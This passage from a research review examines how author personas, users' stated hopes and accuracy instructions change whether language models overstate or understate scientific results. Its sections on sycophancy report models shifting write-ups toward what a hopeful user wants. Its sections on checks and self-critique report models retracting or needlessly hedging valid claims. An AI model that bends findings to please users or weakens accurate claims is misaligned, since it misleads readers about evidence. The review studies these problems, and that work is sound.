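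The results for trained warmth are therefore a poor estimate of what an author persona in a prompt would do. Basil and colleagues and Luz de Araujo and colleagues both found that prompting models with expert roles left most models' accuracy almost unchanged, which is also evidence against the idea that a prompted persona broadly changes a model's character.

### Personas inside the model

Researchers can also induce a persona without writing a prompt or retraining the model. They record the model's internal activity while it plays a role, subtract its activity as the default assistant, and get a direction that represents the role. They then add this direction to the model's activity while it answers other questions:

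h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activity at one layer of the model, v is the direction and α sets the strength.

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested this in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, using philosophical questions where the user had stated an opinion. Directions for a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate made both models less inclined to agree with the user. In Gemma, these directions had on average 68% of the effect of a direction built specifically to reduce sycophancy, and in Qwen they had 98%. Random directions also reduced agreement in Qwen, so part of the effect there may come simply from disturbing the model.

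Qwen gave the correct answer on all 16 factual claims tested, both with and without the skeptic and judge directions, so the directions didn't make it reject true statements. The sample is small, but it suggests that a role can make a model less agreeable without making it less accurate.

A role's name didn't reliably predict what its direction would do. Gemma became less sycophantic when the team pushed it towards the "scientist" direction, but Qwen became less sycophantic when they pushed it away from that direction. Directions for agreeable roles, such as a peacekeeper, didn't reliably increase sycophancy in either model.

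Accuracy tests of this kind also need to control for a general decline in response quality. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that responses became steadily less coherent and less relevant as steering got stronger. A model that gives wrong answers under a strong persona direction may therefore simply be malfunctioning. Neither study measured hedging, so the effect of a persona direction on claim strength is still unknown.

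### Whether one persona effect predicts another

If a persona changed a model's whole character, the persona's effect on one task should help predict its effect on others. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested a narrower prediction. They used 181 questions about opinions, decisions and social judgments to learn how training had changed the effect of each of 57 persona attributes, then made predictions for 45 new questions of the same kinds.

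Treating the attributes and tasks separately gave better predictions than a single multiplier in six of the seven model pairs, but the improvement was statistically clear in only two. The improvement was also small; in OLMo-3, where the evidence was strongest, the typical prediction error fell by about 4%.

The paper describes persona effects as predictable, but patterns from one model pair were much less useful for predicting the effects in another. After an adjustment for overall strength, these patterns predicted less accurately than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. Rewording the prompt also made earlier measurements less useful.

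A trait's effect also depended on what else was in the prompt. When the team inserted a trait into a full personal profile, the base models showed only 2% to 10% of the effect that the trait had alone. If author personas behave the same way, "senior statistician" may have much less effect in a long system prompt than in a short one.

None of these tests involved open-ended writing, but they are a good reason not to assume that Qiu and colleagues' scores apply to another model or another wording of the same role. There is also little newer evidence. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of models' verbal habits and sycophancy up to October 2026, found few comparable measurements for the latest releases.

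### Separating persona drift from sycophancy

An experiment could separate the effect of an author persona from that of a hopeful user by varying both while the results stay fixed.

For the walking study, the system prompt would assign no persona, an enthusiast or a cautious author. The user's message would express a hope that walking helps, a hope that it makes no difference, or no hope at all. In the last case, it would include an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Every combination would use the same results and the same request. These are invented rates of overstatement:

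| Persona | User hopes walking helps | No stated hope | User hopes it makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| Enthusiast | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| Cautious author | 12% | 10% | 8% |

The middle column shows persona drift, since the user has given the model no cue. The enthusiast persona raises the rate by 40 percentage points, and the cautious one lowers it by 25. The top row shows sycophancy, because the rate moves 15 points in whichever direction the user hopes for.

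The other cells show whether the persona changes how the model responds to the user. The enthusiast persona doesn't change it, since the user's hopes still move the rate by 15 points each way, but with the cautious author a hopeful user adds only 2 points. A researcher would also need to score understatements, since a user who hopes for no difference might get a write-up that hides a real one.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. With 100 write-ups per cell, the 13-point gap between those two increases would have a standard error of about 8 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 400 per cell, the standard error would fall to about 4 points.

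It would also need to run separately on each model. Without a persona, the sycophancy rates of Shah and colleagues' 13 models ranged from 0.12 to 1.00, and a model that already agrees every time can't become more sycophantic.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment with author personas and research results. The closest is Fu and colleagues' study of political questions, in which personas shifted the models' positions but barely changed how far users then moved those positions. If the same is true of research write-ups, a cautious persona would make models overstate less often overall, but a hopeful user would still push them toward overstatement about as much.

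Fu and colleagues also found that a user's identity and opinion together usually had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. A message such as "I run a walking charity and hope this works" combines both, so the experiment should first test a message that expresses the hope without mentioning the charity.

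## Instructions and checks that keep claims at the strength of the results

The easiest remedy for overstatement is to tell the model not to overstate. Researchers have tested several such instructions, with results ranging from partial improvement to clear deterioration. Instructions seem to work best when the model also has the full evidence.

### Telling a model to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one at a time, to their prompts for rewriting scientific findings. They told the model to keep the meaning intact, then to add nothing unsupported, and finally not to shift the certainty of the original. Together, the three instructions reduced average certainty distortion across five models from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for the New York Times versions.

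The news prompt, which gives the model the role of a journalist, originally produced 13.7 percentage points more distortion than the paraphrasing prompt. With the added instructions, it produced only 1.8 points more. The instructions therefore removed most of the extra distortion that came with the journalist prompt, but much less of the distortion that models introduce anyway.

The instruction about certainty produced most of the drop in paraphrases that sounded more certain than the source. Their share fell from 26.7% to 24.6% with the other two instructions, then to 19.4% when Belem and colleagues added this one. By subtraction, 20.7% of paraphrases sounded less certain. The team always added the certainty instruction last, so we don't know how well it works alone.

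Increases and decreases were then about equally common. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average, but individual rewrites can still be inaccurate. Some of the remaining 40% is probably noise from the judge, but Belem and colleagues are right to conclude that the prompt mostly rebalanced the errors.

### When asking for accuracy backfires

Peters and Chin-Yee compared a simple request for a summary with two other prompts. One included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had done well in earlier research on prompts. The other told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

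Across all the models, the step-by-step prompt had no significant effect, and the accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% CI 1.11 to 3.26). The results for individual models varied a lot. This table shows how many of the 80 medical abstracts with restricted conclusions each model made broad:

| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
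| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 58 (73%) | 61 (76%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 51 (64%) | 67 (84%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 57 (71%) | 73 (91%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 26 (33%) | 8 (10%) |

The accuracy prompt made DeepSeek much worse and Claude 3.5 Sonnet somewhat better, so the average is a poor guide to any one model.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the prompt may have caused something like "ironic rebound", in which people who try not to think of something think of it more. They haven't tested this, and it's a loose analogy. The model also may not have treated a broader conclusion as an inaccuracy, since the prompt didn't mention scope. That could explain why the instruction failed to help, but not why it made things worse. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers build in an instruction to report results in the past tense, which would be more specific, but they didn't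 test that either.

Newer models can have the opposite problem. When Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to make paragraphs scientifically accurate, it softened 31% of the authors' claims and retracted 6.6%. When they asked it to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warranted, it retracted only 3.1% and added fewer unsupported qualifications (0.39 per 100 words instead of 0.61), but it still softened 31%. The model was given only the paragraph, so it couldn't determine what the evidence warranted.

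Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, isn't a reliable remedy. In Peters and Chin-Yee's data, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding, which is the same as temperature 0, increased certainty distortion. The first team measured breadth and the second measured certainty, in mostly different models, so both results could be right.

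### Instructions together with the evidence

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested whether instructions work better when the model has the evidence. Two models wrote reports on 61 research questions. Every prompt gave the model the role of a professional researcher. Some prompts also told it to state the conditions under which a result held, report disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion, and use conclusive language only where the sources clearly warranted it. The models worked either from a web search or from the full text of the documents cited in their web-search reports.

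GPT-5 then compared each main conclusion with evidence from the cited documents and scored it from 1 to 5 by how much repair it needed. A score of 2 meant that the claim needed an extra caveat, and a score of 3 or more meant that the claim itself had to change. The table gives the share of claims that scored 3 or more:

| Model | Web search | Web search and instructions | Full documents | Full documents and instructions |
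|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 26% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% | 44% | 51% | 25% |

The instructions and the documents did more together than either did alone. One likely reason is that the models had rarely read their sources closely. In the original reports, GPT-5.6 Luna had opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 had fetched the full text of 2%. Because a model can't report limitations it hasn't seen, someone who assigns an author persona should supply the full results and limitations, not just an abstract.

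The scores are fairly credible, since GPT-5 gave the same score as a human annotator for 56% of 73 claims, and two human annotators matched each other for 58%. But the scale has no score for a claim that is too weak, so some of the improvement could have come from unwarranted hedging.

### PRISM: using a persona only where it helps

Hu and colleagues took a different approach after finding that expert personas made small models less accurate. Their system, PRISM, tries to keep the benefits of a persona and switch it off for requests where it does harm. Training has five stages:

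1. The model writes questions suited to each of 12 personas.
2. It answers each question with and without the matching persona.
3. The same model compares the two answers twice, in both orders. The persona's answer wins only if the model prefers it both times.
4. A small classifier, called a gate, learns to predict from a request whether the persona's answer would win.
5. An adapter, a small set of extra weights, learns to produce the winning answers without the persona prompt.

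For each new request, the gate turns the adapter on if it estimates at least a 50% chance that the persona will help. Otherwise, the original model answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gate turned the adapter on for about 6% of factual exam questions and 73% to 78% of safety test requests.

Hu and colleagues combined scores for open-ended tasks, factual knowledge and refusal of harmful requests into an overall score out of 100. PRISM raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 71.8 to 73.5, compared with 72.2 when they always used the matching expert persona. Mistral-7B's score rose from 79.9 to 81.5 with PRISM, but fell to 71.4 when they always used the expert persona. PRISM left both models' scores for factual knowledge unchanged. These are modest gains in small models. In two reasoning models, the gate sent over 97% of requests to the original model, so PRISM had little effect.

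None of the scores measured claim strength, and PRISM could make overstatement worse. If the model that compares the answers favors confident wording, the adapter will learn to write that way. The gate also acts before the model has written anything, so it can't check whether the sentences in an abstract overstate a result. A version for research writing would need to compare the drafts with the results and reject any that claimed too much or too little.

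### A claim list fixed before the persona writes

A proposed two-step procedure could do that for any persona without special training, but there seem to be no published tests of it with author personas.

A researcher first lists the claims that the results support, with each claim's effect, uncertainty, population and causal status. The language model then writes from this list in the author persona. Finally, a checker without a persona compares each sentence with the list.

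For the walking study, with the heart rate result included, the list might look like this:

| Outcome | Effect | Uncertainty | Population | Causal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | 3 mmHg lower in walkers than in drivers | 95% CI 1 to 5 | 2,400 office workers in one city | Association only |
| Resting heart rate | Difference of 0 beats per minute | 95% CI −1 to 1 | The same workers | Association only |

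An enthusiast persona writes:

> Walking to work lowers office workers' systolic blood pressure by 3 mmHg. It remains unclear whether walking is related to heart rate.

The sentence about blood pressure overstates the result by turning an association into a cause and extending the finding from one city to office workers in general. The sentence about heart rate understates the result, because the narrow interval shows that walkers and drivers had very similar heart rates. An enthusiast might well make both errors, since vague wording about heart rate hides a disappointing result. A check for exaggeration alone would miss the second error.

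A corrected version might be:

> Among 2,400 office workers in one city, those who walked to work had systolic blood pressure 3 mmHg lower than those who drove (95% CI 1 to 5). The two groups had almost the same resting heart rate (difference 0 beats per minute, 95% CI −1 to 1).

The correction should change only what conflicts with the list, so that the persona keeps its style wherever the style does no harm.

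The checker could use the labels that Liao and colleagues developed to track authors' claims through a revision: kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted and dropped. It would label the heart rate result "dropped" because the persona left it out. The checker would also need a label for claims that the persona added, such as an invented figure for strokes.

A person should review the sentences that the checker flags, and some that it passes. When two other models repeated Liao and colleagues' tracking on 762 claims, one chose the same label as the main model for 73% of them and the other for 81%. This level of agreement is useful but too low for the checker to run unsupervised. Their model judge was even less reliable at identifying overstated claims from a long evidence sheet. A short list that already specifies the causal status should make the task easier,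 but that needs testing.

RIGOURATE could help find overstatements, but not understatements. The list also doesn't check the choice of analysis, so if an agent made that choice, the researcher would need something like an m-value to see whether the result was unusual.

### Similar methods

Several systems already use parts of this procedure. *ResearchLoop* (2026) describes a ledger that records each claim and the evidence it requires before anyone polishes the prose. The ledger is meant to keep claims from growing in scope, but the paper doesn't claim that the ledger improves research. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) tests whether a model can label claims as supported, contradicted, mixed or lacking evidence, and send the doubtful ones back to the author. The model did substantially better than simple word-matching methods.

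*ScienceJudge* (2026) comes closer to the sentence-by-sentence comparison by checking each sentence of an AI-generated scientific paragraph against a set of evidence. The system took first place in a 2026 competition on that task. It detects errors but doesn't correct them.

Other systems change the text. In *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), a tool called AutoPaper checks the support and hedging of each claim, then accepts, downgrades or rejects it. Downgrading or rejecting would deal with an overstated claim, but the tool has no option to strengthen a claim that is too weak. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes a system that has several models vote on each claim in a news summary and makes small edits where the evidence contradicts a claim.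 It would probably not add many of the missing hedges, since a sentence can be too certain without contradicting its source.

In the closest test of revising with a list, Singha Roy and colleagues gave models their own reports to revise, with extracts of the evidence for and against each main claim. Scores on an expert-written checklist rose by 4.4 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 12.0 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 when the models revised without evidence. The extracts worked at least as well as the full documents and were much shorter. However, the checklist measured the overall quality of the reports, so the result doesn't show that the claims matched the evidence better.

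### What the checks can cost

A check aimed only at hype can reward needless hedging. Liao and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, score paragraphs from 1 to 10. When the researchers deleted only the unsupported qualifications from 144 paragraphs, the average overall score fell by 0.82 and the soundness score by 1.12, although PhD students had judged most of a sample of such qualifications redundant. Some of the drop may reflect lost content, since scores fell more when the deletions were longer. Even so, a developer who used these scores to choose between drafts would tend to choose the more hedged ones.

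Asking a model to criticize and revise its own draft can be worse. After one round, GPT-5.5 had retracted 11% of the human authors' claims, GPT-5.6 Sol 18%, GPT-6 Astra 25% and Claude Opus 5.5 only 1.2%. Over three rounds, the paragraphs grew to two or three times their original length. The models had no results to consult, so they were revising in response to their own criticisms. A claim list would give them a firmer basis for checking the draft.

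Models also follow explicit instructions less reliably when they have a role, as Ji and colleagues found. The instruction "Do not use causal language" may therefore work in a neutral prompt but fail when the model is writing as an enthusiast. This is the main reason to have a separate model without the persona do the checking, even though it adds a model call and takes some of a researcher's time.
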